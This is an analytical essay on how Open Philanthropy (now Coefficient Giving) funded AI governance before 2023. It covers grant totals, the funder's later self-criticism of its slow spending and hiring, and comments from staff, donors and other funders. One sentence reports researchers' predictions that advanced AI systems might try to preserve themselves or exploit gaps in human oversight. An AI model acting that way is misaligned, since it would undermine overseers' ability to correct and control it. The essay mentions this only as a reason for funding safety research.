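Berger and Oehlsen remember an early focus on academic research, but apart from CSET, universities received only 7% of the counted money up to the end of 2022. The tables leave out $13,277,348 that Open Philanthropy gave MIT in March 2022 for research on trends in AI and their effects, because the grant's title mentions neither policy nor governance. But Muehlhauser had put an earlier grant to MIT, for the researcher Neil Thompson, in his top band, and the 2022 grant appears to continue that work. Counting it as governance would more than double the total for 2022, to $24.4 million, and raise the universities' share outside CSET from 7% to 48%.

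CSET is also hard to classify. It seems more useful to count it as a think tank, because its staff wrote for officials and its founding director came from government. On that count, most of the money went to analysis for policymakers. CSET could also be called academic, since Open Philanthropy paid the money to Georgetown and CSET has hosted students and published research. Universities would then have received nearly all the money. Either way, the complaint that Open Philanthropy funded only academic research remote from policymaking doesn't fit the record well.

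The records better support the complaint that the programme neglected advocacy. None of the counted grants had campaigning for a particular policy as its stated main purpose. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that the programme supported "research and advocacy" for the few goals it had come to favour, but his examples were two publications on gaining confidence in AI systems. One was by Andrew Lohn, and Good Ventures lists a related grant of $30,751 to RAND for research on the subject. The Wilson Center's seminars were also meant to influence people in Washington, at least by getting them to pay attention. The publications and seminars were much less direct forms of advocacy than drafting a bill and finding a senator to sponsor it, as the experts in Muehlhauser's nuclear example did.

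Work on standards was a little closer to writing rules. In July 2021 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research groups, received $300,000 to help develop AI safety standards and put them into practice. It received another $210,000 for standards in 2022. These two known grants equal 0.5% of what CSET received. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* also mentions a companion grant to another Berkeley centre, but that grant is missing from the table.

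The figures for training are almost certainly too low. Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship, which Muehlhauser recommended to readers in 2021, does not appear under that name among the counted grants. The nearest match is a "policy fellowship" at Georgetown, which received $239,061 in December 2022. The 2020 scholarships for people pursuing AI policy careers, which Muehlhauser put in his top band, are also missing. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* reproduces text in which Open Philanthropy was still waiting to hear which applicants would accept and promised to publish the total later.

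### Other funders

The FTX Future Fund is the largest unknown for 2022. If even a tenth of its roughly $100 million in grants went to AI governance, that would be $10 million, nearly as much as the table's total for Open Philanthropy that year. Grantees also might not receive all the money they had been promised. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited affected Future Fund grantees to apply for funding, and any grants it made to them would replace money already counted in the Future Fund's total.

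The Long-Term Future Fund is a clearer case of double counting. The fund's managers reported in EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of its money in 2022.

The managers also said they were unsure how much money they would have, and had put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants that met their funding bar. Because these proposals were good by the fund's own standard, the hold is direct evidence of a shortage of money. It is less clear evidence about governance before 2023, because the fund also paid for technical research and other work, and the hold came after FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million.

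### What a grants database leaves out

Open Philanthropy listed governance and technical grants under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the heading's total is much larger than the amount given for governance. In 2022 it made at least 47 grants under that heading, worth about $72 million. By the rule used here, 15% of that money was for governance, or 34% if the MIT grant is included. Most of the rest went to technical work, such as $10.7 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

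Some of the money for training people is recorded under headings other than AI. In February 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours received $2,893,125, which Good Ventures filed under "Effective Altruism". Muehlhauser estimated that less than 35% of the grant supported governance, through advice to people considering careers in AI policy. That upper limit would be just over $1 million, or about two thirds of the known governance total for that year. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI and other subjects, received $2,009,000 in 2022 from the programme for growing the effective altruism community. Counting only the AI programme's grants leaves out both and so understates the funder's interest in training.

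A grant's heading can also change. A $58,141 grant to develop a course at the University of Illinois has been listed at different times under community growth and AI risk. Totals by heading for the same year can therefore differ between copies of the database, even if Open Philanthropy made no new grants in between.

The amounts listed for grants also change. Open Philanthropy listed its 2023 grant to GovAI as $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, but the amount was $3 million by the time Good Ventures recorded another update that July. Anyone who added up the 2023 grants that spring would have counted only half the later amount for GovAI, with no way of knowing it would increase. The table uses the later figure, although the extra $1.5 million may reflect a decision that Open Philanthropy made in 2024. The amount for a group of technical projects from April 2022 was also revised, with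 $14.5 million listed in one version and $16.6 million in another.

The databases also contain only the grants that the funders chose to publish. They don't include applications that Open Philanthropy rejected, or projects that people never proposed because they expected a rejection. In a year with $1.5 million in known grants, Muehlhauser's team could have turned down ten good proposals or approved every good one it saw.

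## Open Philanthropy's published reviews of its own record

Open Philanthropy has published several reviews that show which of its decisions it later regretted. Grant records don't show this. Alexander Berger, who co-founded the organisation, became co-chief executive in 2021 and has run it alone since July 2023, wrote nearly all of the reviews. He signed the annual reviews of March 2024, March 2025 and March 2026, and wrote or co-wrote essays in between. Before 2023 he mostly worked on global health, farm animals and American domestic policy, so on AI he is largely judging his colleagues' decisions.

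### Ready grantees and too few staff

When Berger wrote the March 2024 review, some critics were complaining that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy. He replied that its grantees disagreed with one another. For example, it had funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models could help people make biological weapons. He also said that he wanted more funders to join the field. He defended Open Philanthropy's early start by saying that grantees were "well-prepared" for the debates of 2023, but allowed that its own part in the year's events was sometimes modest.

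He was more critical of Open Philanthropy's hiring. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the programme staff handling them only doubled. As a result, he wrote, it lacked the people to take up all the opportunities that arose as AI became prominent over "the last couple of years". The slow hiring happened before 2023, but many of the missed opportunities came later.

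Of these reviews, Berger's comes closest to criticising governance funding before 2023. He thought that the staff, including the governance team, had grown too slowly in that period. But he was criticising the number of staff rather than the size of the budget, and he gave no separate figures for governance.

The sevenfold increase is a poor guide to governance grants. Their known total fell between 2019 and 2022 if CSET is included, and rose from zero if it is excluded. Berger probably didn't count CSET's full $55 million award toward 2019, because seven times that is $385 million, more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2022.

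He also thought the organisation had given too few people the chance to lead. Until January 2024, the four most senior programme leaders on the catastrophic-risk side had all been at the organisation for at least five years, and three of them for at least eight. Berger almost missed the chance to hire Howie Lempel, who now ran that side. He only found out that Lempel was considering his next job because Muehlhauser mentioned it. But Berger pointed out that there were few experienced professionals to recruit because other funders had long neglected these risks. He expected to hire ten to fifteen people from a round that was nearly over, but worried that too many of them would be junior.

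### A higher bar and a plan to double spending

Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar for catastrophic-risk work after FTX collapsed. It had wrongly expected the Future Fund to provide tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, better projects would go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy could be more selective. Berger also wanted to avoid what he called the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX years.

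Berger planned to keep the higher bar and still roughly double catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years. That would only work if the number of good projects kept growing. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of projects above its bar had been growing by about 50% a year because more people were joining the field. Early evidence suggested that this growth might be slowing. If it stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to other causes, and Berger had not decided which.

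If the supply of fundable projects grows 50% a year, it doubles in less than two years and more than triples in three, so a plan to double spending over a few years could fall behind. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's EA Forum copy of the review thought the plan might be "wildly conservative". The commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the previous year, less than 1% of the $20 billion or more it could in principle spend. Many people who had thought most about the question expected transformative AI within ten years.

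A reply on Open Philanthropy's behalf said the main reason for the low spending was a lack of staff, and that it was not finding as many qualified candidates as it wanted. Another comment suggested Open Philanthropy could give away more dollars per hour of staff time, as it had when it backed Matheny at CSET and RAND.

The 50% estimate also supports a defence of low spending in earlier years. If the supply of good projects grew at that rate for three years, it started at less than a third of its final size. Grants grew more than twice as fast over the three years from 2019 to 2022. The two periods may overlap only partly, but spending seems to have outpaced the supply of good projects. The funder may have been catching up from a low base, or accepting weaker projects while FTX's money made funding look abundant.

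This defence has a weakness, because the supply of projects depended partly on earlier grants and so wasn't wholly outside Open Philanthropy's control. Open Philanthropy attributed the growth to people joining the field, and it had paid to train some of them. At 50% annual growth, starting a year earlier would have meant 50% more projects at every later date. But nobody knows how much faster the field could have grown with more money, and the growth estimate covers biosecurity as well as AI.

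### The delay on lead poisoning

In the same review, Open Philanthropy admits much more plainly that it delayed acting on lead poisoning. An estimated half of children in low- and middle-income countries have blood lead levels at which the World Health Organization recommends action, but Open Philanthropy hesitated at several points. At first its staff reasoned that GiveWell "had it covered". In July 2022 it hired James Snowden, who had run GiveWell's work on lead and was to bring those grants with him. It then spent nine months on further research, which confirmed the case for acting. In March 2023 it was about to start looking for someone to lead the work, but it postponed the search until it had settled its budgets.

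Berger concluded from this that as an organisation grows, its need for confidence can lead to "mistakes of omission", and that it should take partial steps on the best opportunities while it continues to investigate. He may have had good reason not to apply this lesson to AI governance. Reducing the lead in children's blood clearly benefits them, and each new investigation strengthened the case for acting. In AI governance, Muehlhauser was still unsure after his investigations which policy goals would help. Open Philanthropy had also taken partial steps there, including funding CSET and several training programmes.

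Still, some governance grants would have been worth making under almost any view of which policies were best. One example is training people who could advise a government, since they could also advise it against a bad law. If staff delayed such grants to wait for clearer policy goals, they made much the same mistake as with lead. Berger did not say whether they had delayed any.

### What Berger called "too slow"

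A year later, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) discussed the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy had committed to technical AI safety research in 2024. "In retrospect, I think that rate of spending was too slow," he wrote, adding that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its support for technical work "earlier" and was now catching up. "Earlier" could mean 2023 or some years before it, but he was discussing technical research throughout.

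Berger gave two reasons for the slow pace. The first was the difficulty of hiring senior people. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities, and a search for an experienced outsider to replace her failed. Peter Favaloro took on the grants late in the year. The second was that earlier technical grants had disappointed Open Philanthropy. He thought the organization had been slow to notice that AI progress was making such research more useful. Researchers had long predicted that advanced systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit gaps in human oversight. With more capable models, they could test those predictions and try out countermeasures.

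Favaloro had already said on the EA Forum that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back grants, but that when Open Philanthropy looked for projects it was missing, it was surprised by how few were excellent and ready to start. Open Philanthropy then published an open call for proposals with at least $40 million to give away. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped its technical safety grants more than triple in a year. They came to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 awards, compared with $46 million the year before.

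That increase is a reason for caution when a funder reports seeing few good opportunities, as Muehlhauser did about governance in 2021. Some of the new projects probably became possible only because AI had improved. Others may have existed all along, or people may have designed them because Open Philanthropy asked. The governance team didn't issue its first request for proposals until 2024, nine years after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. An earlier request might have found little, but it would have tested whether good opportunities were actually scarce.

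Berger's admissions of slowness cover different programmes and periods:

| Published | What was slow | Programme | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Hiring | All catastrophic risks, including AI governance | Mainly 2019–2022 |
| March 2024 | Starting work in earnest | Lead exposure | 2019–2023 |
| March 2025 | Spending | Technical AI safety | 2024, perhaps earlier |
| March 2025 | Hiring | AI information security | "Recent years" |
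| March 2026 | A "slow start" on spending | Technical AI safety | Refers back to the 2025 review |

Open Philanthropy's statement that it was "too slow" is about technical safety work, and the only spending figure attached to it is for 2024, so quoting it as a verdict on governance funding before 2023 is a mistake. Open Philanthropy repeated the admission in October 2025 in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which says it had been slow to act on the rising value of "technical safety work".

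Berger's reasons don't fully apply to governance either. Technical researchers can experiment on a more capable model, but policy analysts can't learn from it whether licensing AI developers would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Trouble with hiring could have slowed both programmes, and his 2024 review suggests that it did. That could support an argument that governance spending was also too slow, but showing this would require evidence from the governance programme.

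Berger's admission about information security is a little closer to governance. He thought Open Philanthropy had "probably been too slow" to hire dedicated staff for this work, which includes protecting model weights (the numbers that a trained AI system runs on) from theft. Open Philanthropy had recognised the problem early, but in recent years nobody on its staff had clearly been responsible for it. Think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security also study the subject with its support, so the staffing gap may have affected some policy research. Berger did not estimate how many grants Open Philanthropy had missed.

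### The backlash against regulation

Berger was also disappointed by AI policy in 2024, but because of political setbacks rather than too little giving by Open Philanthropy. Governments were less interested in AI safety than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing models. Much-discussed forums in the US Senate had produced no significant legislation, and the lobby against regulation was better organised. France had renamed its follow-up to the earlier safety summits the AI Action Summit and made safety a minor part of it.

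He had not predicted so much opposition and did not know how much of it was inevitable, given the growing economic stakes. He wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps". The original version of the California bill, for instance, seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. He also asked whether the field could realistically have prepared better for a more hostile debate.

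These doubts complicate the argument that funders should have paid for more advocacy before 2023. More money might have produced experienced lobbyists who would have drafted a less provocative bill, but it might also have provoked the opposition sooner. Berger's question about preparation resembles the complaint that the field was not ready for sudden demand. But in 2023 the field needed experts to advise governments that wanted help, while a year later it needed people who could argue with organised opponents.

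### The early strategy in later essays

Later in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen returned to the early years. They explained the focus on research and training, and wrote that Open Philanthropy had given its grantees a lot of freedom and had knowingly funded people who disagreed about both the risks and the remedies. They considered this "a feature of our approach, not a bug".

They expressed no regret about how fast AI safety had grown, but they said the field still faced a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck", with too few people and institutions to keep up with the technology. By comparison, climate science has tens of thousands of researchers, and nuclear safety has decades of institutional knowledge. The bottleneck could mean that a decade of training grants had been too small, or that AI advanced faster than almost any field could have grown.

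In its appeal for more funders, Open Philanthropy also identified a shortage of independent donors. It argued that the source of money matters more in policy work than in delivering medicine, for example; conservative groups gain credibility from conservative donors, and European groups from European donors. Many of its leading grantees also did not want to rely on one source for most of their income. Open Philanthropy said that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not have been a good fit for Good Ventures.

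If that was also true before 2023, a larger budget from Good Ventures could not have filled every gap in governance funding, and in some cases it might have made a grantee less credible. Only additional donors could have filled the remaining gaps, and few were interested then. However, the essay was meant to recruit such donors, so it was bound to emphasise how much remained unfunded. It said that Open Philanthropy could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

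In late 2025, Berger wrote about regret more generally in *Four Lessons From $4 Billion in Impact-focused Giving*, an essay in the magazine Stanford Social Innovation Review. "Some of our largest regrets are not investing in neglected areas sooner," he wrote, again giving lead poisoning as his example. He presented AI safety as a success in which early money had gone unusually far.

Berger's evidence for that success was a training programme now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was a side project of students connected with Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. This is a good example of a small early grant that succeeded, but MATS mainly trains technical researchers.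 It is also one of the programmes that survived, and Berger did not say how many similar grants achieved little.

He was more cautious about biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had helped build that field before the COVID-19 pandemic, but he called the global response "deeply suboptimal" and saw few of the necessary reforms afterwards. Governments can have experts available and still respond badly, so the disappointments in AI policy in 2024 don't by themselves show that funders had trained too few people.

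The essay also described a change in how Open Philanthropy chooses causes. It had always considered a problem's importance, how much others neglected it, and whether a funder could make progress on it. In recent years it had given less weight to the last, because chances to make progress "can open and close unexpectedly". In March 2024, Berger had counted the burst of AI laws and summits as a reason to spend more. But a funder that increases its budget only once governments are interested will often be too late to train people for the first round of decisions. The newer reasoning implies that weak political interest in 2018 was a poor reason to hold back on governance, though Berger didn't draw that conclusion, and Open Philanthropy never gave political indifference as its main reason.

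Open Philanthropy's housing grants show that it was willing to fund advocacy early on. In 2015 it began supporting the "Yes in My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding. One grant allowed Brian Hanlon, who had been volunteering while working at the US Forest Service, to organise full-time. He went on to found California YIMBY, an advocacy group. Academics already broadly agreed that zoning rules raised rents, but the movement lacked people to make that case to politicians. AI campaigners had no comparable agreement to promote. The contrast supports Muehlhauser's account, because a general reluctance to fund campaigns would have affected housing too.

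In his March 2026 letter, published by Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that the early AI work had felt "highly speculative" and that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had limited it "at first". Muehlhauser had named the same two problems in 2021. Berger did not say when they eased, so it is unclear from his letter how much they still limited the work in the years just before ChatGPT.

Berger also wrote in the letter that many of the funder's best grants had existed only because staff recruited a founder or in effect created an organisation, which suggests that the shortage of good grants was not entirely fixed. Once these projects existed, they turned out to be far above the funding bar. Such work takes much more staff time per dollar at first but can bring benefits later. A team that waited for proposals before 2023 would have missed these opportunities, however well it judged applications.

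### How much weight the reviews deserve

Berger has reason to be candid about the early AI decisions, since he was not responsible for most of them and wrote in 2026 that he had at first doubted whether the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He has also criticised himself for failing to object to Wytham Abbey and for putting too little effort into senior hiring. Such admissions hurt a funder's reputation more than they help it, so they deserve more trust than its claims of success.

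Open Philanthropy also uses the reviews to advertise jobs and, increasingly, to seek money from other donors, who supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. Admitting past slowness can help with both if the remedy is already under way. For example, the regret about hiring came with a list of vacancies. By the time of the next review, Open Philanthropy had raised $104 million with other donors to fight lead poisoning, and Berger's criticism of technical safety spending appeared alongside the open call. By contrast, Open Philanthropy can't now remedy any underspending on governance in 2018. It would also have been awkward for it to say in 2024 that it should have funded more lobbying, because critics were already accusing it of having too much influence.

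Even without such motives, an annual review is an unlikely place to reassess grants from six years earlier. But Berger looked back to 2019 when he discussed hiring and lead, so the format can't fully explain why he left governance out. He may have thought the pace was right, or he may never have examined it closely. None of his reviews includes figures on the governance proposals staff rejected before 2023 or describes what became of those projects.

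His praise for the early work is harder to use as evidence about pace. In March 2025, he called the early view of AI and the field-building that followed "very prescient". In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said the early bets "look quite prescient". Open Philanthropy took AI seriously years before most donors did. But if it foresaw how important AI would become, it also had more reason than anyone else to expand quickly, so its foresight doesn't show whether it moved fast enough.

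His regret about hiring is easier to check against later events. The staff shortage persisted after he acknowledged it and the organisation began recruiting. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* still named staff time as the main obstacle to having more impact.

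## What individual staff, donors and other funders have said since 2023

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were saying that they needed more colleagues several months before Berger admitted to slow hiring. In *AMA* ("ask me anything"), Coefficient Giving, Cotra and colleagues (2023) invited questions in October 2023 about a hiring round for more than 20 positions in the catastrophic-risk teams. Ajeya Cotra, who then ran the technical safety grants, was hiring for her own team. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought this was far below where it should be and that more staff could readily double it. She seems to have defined technical safety narrowly, because Open Philanthropy lists about $48 million in grants under its AI heading for 2022, excluding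 the governance grants and the one to MIT.

Technical giving did roughly double by 2024, but Berger still judged that year's rate too slow. Cotra gave no such estimate for governance, saying only that all four catastrophic-risk teams, including Muehlhauser's, were "heavily capacity constrained right now".

Discussing Open Philanthropy's hiring, one employee recalled rounds that ended with no hires, and others in which the team would have hired nobody if the best one to three candidates had dropped out. The employee guessed, without much confidence, that the bar for applicants had been somewhat too high in the past. If so, Open Philanthropy could have grown faster by hiring more of the people who applied. The employee did not say which years or jobs this applied to.

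### Proposals in the queue

Julian Hazell left the governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years, and soon afterwards published a post urging others to become grantmakers. He wrote that he had regularly seen proposals plausibly above the funding bar turned down or left waiting too long, mostly because the team had too few people to assess them. The team also had a steady stream of ideas for new projects that nobody found time to explore. This is the most direct account of good governance proposals being rejected or delayed for lack of staff, but it covers only the period after ChatGPT had made the subject popular, so it isn't evidence that proposals were delayed in earlier years such as 2019.

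Hazell wrote that even at a funder that had made AI grants for a decade, there were a surprising number of important areas that few people had studied closely, and a newcomer who spent a week or so on one of them could find exciting opportunities. The team was smaller before 2023, so it had probably left even more unexplored. Some of the scarcity that Muehlhauser described in 2021 may therefore have been due to the team not having looked. But a week's research that finds opportunities in 2025 might not have found them in 2019, when governments were less interested in AI and there were fewer people to fund.

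Muehlhauser now sees staff time as central to the problem, though it was not among the three bottlenecks he listed in 2021. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted under his EA Forum name, lukeprog (2026), he predicted that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organisation hired one fewer person, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

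The two accounts describe very different conditions for grantmaking. One recruit directing $30 million a year would direct more than the total of all known governance grants in 2022, including the MIT grant. Few organisations in the field in 2019 could have used such sums, so Muehlhauser's figures don't show how much an extra grantmaker would have achieved then.

In 2026 Muehlhauser's team closed its open call for governance proposals to spend more time recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations. He said that this had gone well and that, by his count, dozens of projects still needed founders, including a credible scorecard of AI companies.

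### Doubts about the shortage

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he couldn't make sense of this account. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund gave evaluators like him a month or two to look into such groups, then granted millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this worked, and that if it didn't, the fund was doing harm and should stop.

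Muehlhauser answered that a group could be doing well and still have a funding gap for several reasons. It might want money from someone other than Coefficient Giving, or have found new uses for money since its last grant. It might be waiting for an assessment that nobody had time to make. Or its uses for the money might be good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. More staff to assess grants would help a group that was waiting, but not one whose plans fell below the bar.

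The same distinction applies to the scarcity that Muehlhauser reported in 2021. Someone with a lower bar could have found plenty to fund in the same field.

Alexander had also understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years of experience, but Hazell and Muehlhauser both said this was wrong. Muehlhauser named four people he had hired out of university, including Hazell, and said that all of them had moved large sums and helped shape the team's strategy within 18 months. A shortage of experienced people to manage such hires limited their number.

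This weakens Berger's excuse that hiring was slow from 2019 to 2022 because there were few experienced professionals to recruit. If graduates could do much of the work, Open Philanthropy had a larger pool to draw on. The shortage of managers was probably real, but it resulted partly from earlier hiring, since a junior hired in 2018 could have been managing others by 2023. A commenter noted that Muehlhauser's four examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford, so the pool he had in mind may also have been fairly small.

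Others doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 on giving out grants, or 28 per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than 28 people, especially when many grants were renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker objected that it was more useful to count the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them, because much of the job was drawing them in. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and wrote that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

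Aaron Scher, in the same discussion, thought the dispute depended on whether grantmakers can create good organisations. He had not seen enough evidence that they can, and expected it to be very hard. The question matters as much for 2018 as for 2026. If recruiting founders usually works, a larger governance team could have built some of the institutions that the field lacked when governments sought help. If it usually fails, a larger team would mostly have confirmed that there was little to fund. Open Philanthropy's successes don't settle this, because nobody has published how many attempts failed.

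A funder can also speed up by investigating each grant less. Hazell thought in June 2026 that AI safety funders had become less exacting in their grant investigations over the previous year. Lawsen wrote in *More on Deferral*, a recruiting post for the governance team, that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in catastrophic-risk grants in 2026. Trying to reach that figure had led to "big internal changes" meant to make the organisation faster and less bureaucratic. Lawsen's remark implies that procedure had been slowing grants down. The procedure may still have been right when budgets were smaller, because careful investigation then delayed less money.

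### What staff say the early work achieved

In late 2024 or early 2025, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a collection of his short forum posts, that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of sight. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

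Of these, the American chip controls of October 2022 most clearly predate ChatGPT. Most of the others took shape after public interest rose, so they may reflect experts' years of preparation, or how quickly governments and companies could act once they cared. Muehlhauser did not say how many of the people involved had received grants from Open Philanthropy. His account supports the view that early funding was useful, but it gives no reason to think that twice as much would have been wasteful.

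Muehlhauser was less satisfied with the range of groups working on policy. After the American elections of 2024, he wrote that his team had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy groups to fund and had found only a few that met its bar. He said Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some of this work was not the obstacle, since other donors had millions of dollars available. A critic in the thread replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work, because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. They disagree about whether the team was looking in the right places, and the small number of groups it found doesn't settle that.

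Coefficient Giving staff have since described much wider gaps. In an appeal titled *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, they say that after ten years of grants, perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them. The gaps include policy advice and advocacy in countries that others have neglected, and better specifications of how AI models should behave. The staff attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications.

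This is a striking statement from the field's largest funder, and of the staff statements it is the closest to the complaint about the wrong kinds of capacity. But it lists what the field needs now. Hardly anyone in 2018 could have made a case for a group devoted to model specifications, though policy advice in more countries would have been easier to think of.

Karnofsky said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that much of the case for working out AI rules in advance depends on the possibility that events will move faster than anyone expects. A funder that gives this possibility a lot of weight should pay for some preparation before it looks necessary. Karnofsky was talking about the years ahead, and he didn't apply the argument to the grants he had overseen.

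### The donors

In a 2026 interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, was asked how she balanced rigour and urgency. She said that "uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction" and that she wished they had acted faster, though she was referring to lead poisoning, not AI governance.

Tuna did not apply that lesson to AI governance. She described the AI grants as a case of acting early, on the judgement of colleagues who had seen a neglected opportunity. But she said that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health and development, and that she "didn't fully feel the urgency" about AI that her colleagues did. She came to feel it only as AI kept advancing.

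So Tuna, one of the two people who controlled the money, did not share the staff's sense of urgency while the field was small. There is some evidence that this did not hold back individual grants. A participant in the discussion under Muehlhauser's quick takes recalled that Good Ventures had in the past almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Berger wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had historically concentrated on finding enough outstanding grants to reach Good Ventures' spending targets, which suggests that more money was available than there were outstanding projects to fund, although the targets covered all causes. If Tuna's lack of urgency had an effect, it was more likely on how many people Open Philanthropy hired to work on AI, but nobody has said whether it affected hiring.

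Dustin Moskovitz has expressed a different regret, about how few other donors there were. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. In the forum discussion that followed, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the website LessWrong, complained that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from working on ways to bring in other donors. These included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to let donors besides Tallinn give to important causes. Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy to cover the cost of building and running Lightspeed Grants, rather than the grants themselves. He said Open Philanthropy declined after six months of delays, without asking how much he needed.

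Neel Nanda, who took part in the discussion, thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for such programmes himself, since a donor who depends on Open Philanthropy for his grantmaking is not very independent. Habryka agreed that declining was not a crazy decision but said the discouragement had done more damage than the refusal. He had sensed this discouragement mostly in conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

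Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more donors, and that "we have recently lost valuable time and energy" by relying on one. He regretted this and took much of the responsibility. He explained that FTX's arrival had made it feel as if more donors were coming, and that he became preoccupied with the problem again once FTX was gone. "Recently" probably refers to the period from FTX's rise in 2022 to the exchange in 2024. He did not say that Good Ventures had given too little to AI governance, and he could have had the same regret if he thought it gave too large a share.

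He also said that every cause he supports takes some of his energy as well as his money, and he mentioned anxiety about retribution for his political giving that year. Governance work can make enemies, which research on algorithms seldom does. A donor can become unwilling to put up with that before running out of money, and a budget doesn't show this.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund now lists Moskovitz beside Tallinn as a funder of many of its 2026 grants, including AI Safety Camp's. Habryka might have welcomed this arrangement. It gives applicants a second route to Moskovitz's money, with different people judging the proposals, but doesn't add a new donor.

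### Tallinn and the smaller funders

Tallinn was blunter than other funders, but about his investments rather than his grants. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, in the hope of steering AI towards safety and displacing investors who didn't care about the danger. "Plan A failed," he told the news site Semafor in April 2023 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had backed would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He now thought governments should limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model.

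Tallinn's remarks belong with the complaints about the wrong kind of spending. He had tried to influence AI from inside the companies, and concluded that even careful ones could not keep the technology under control. That conclusion could easily lead him to wish he had spent more on people who could help governments set limits, but he did not say so in that interview. In a later exchange with critics, he said it was not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest in Anthropic. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators repeatedly raised doubts at their meetings about whether a grant would help or harm, a worry Muehlhauser shared.

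The pace of Tallinn's grants depended partly on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Under his five-year pledge, his commitment for 2024 was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. That price was $2,100, so he committed $42 million, and he reported giving $51 million. If the lowest price had been half that, his commitment would have halved too, regardless of what AI organisations needed. Much of his wealth is also in startup shares that he can't readily sell, and he has acknowledged that investing now to give later works badly if transformative AI arrives soon.

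He also described the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money as "ridiculously contested" and hoped applicants would raise money more widely. His comments suggest a shortage of money, while the largest funder was reporting a shortage of projects and staff.

The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, has even more unfunded applicants. It supports groups that deal with the harm AI does to people now, such as profiling of migrants or unfair treatment of workers. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund received 325 proposals for one set of grants in 2025 and funded 15, fewer than one in twenty. The fund saw "an abundance of strong work to choose from". About three quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations rather than specialists in technology.

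The contrast with Muehlhauser's account shows how much the supply of good projects depends on the funder's purpose. A trade union or a migrants' rights group can spend a grant on AI work without first forming a view about human extinction, so the European fund could support organisations that already existed. Open Philanthropy wanted work that would reduce a risk few people had thought about. It might still have found useful allies among such groups, since rules on testing and liability can serve both purposes, but many would not have met its standard for funding.

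The European fund advises giving money steadily and with few restrictions. Many of the court and lobbying victories its grantees won in 2025 had taken years of continuous work. When the European Commission turned towards deregulation, the fund also paid a legal academic to identify the provisions most worth defending, so that groups could prepare for negotiations. The fund was commenting on its own recent grants and gave no opinion on whether funders had built the field too slowly before 2023.

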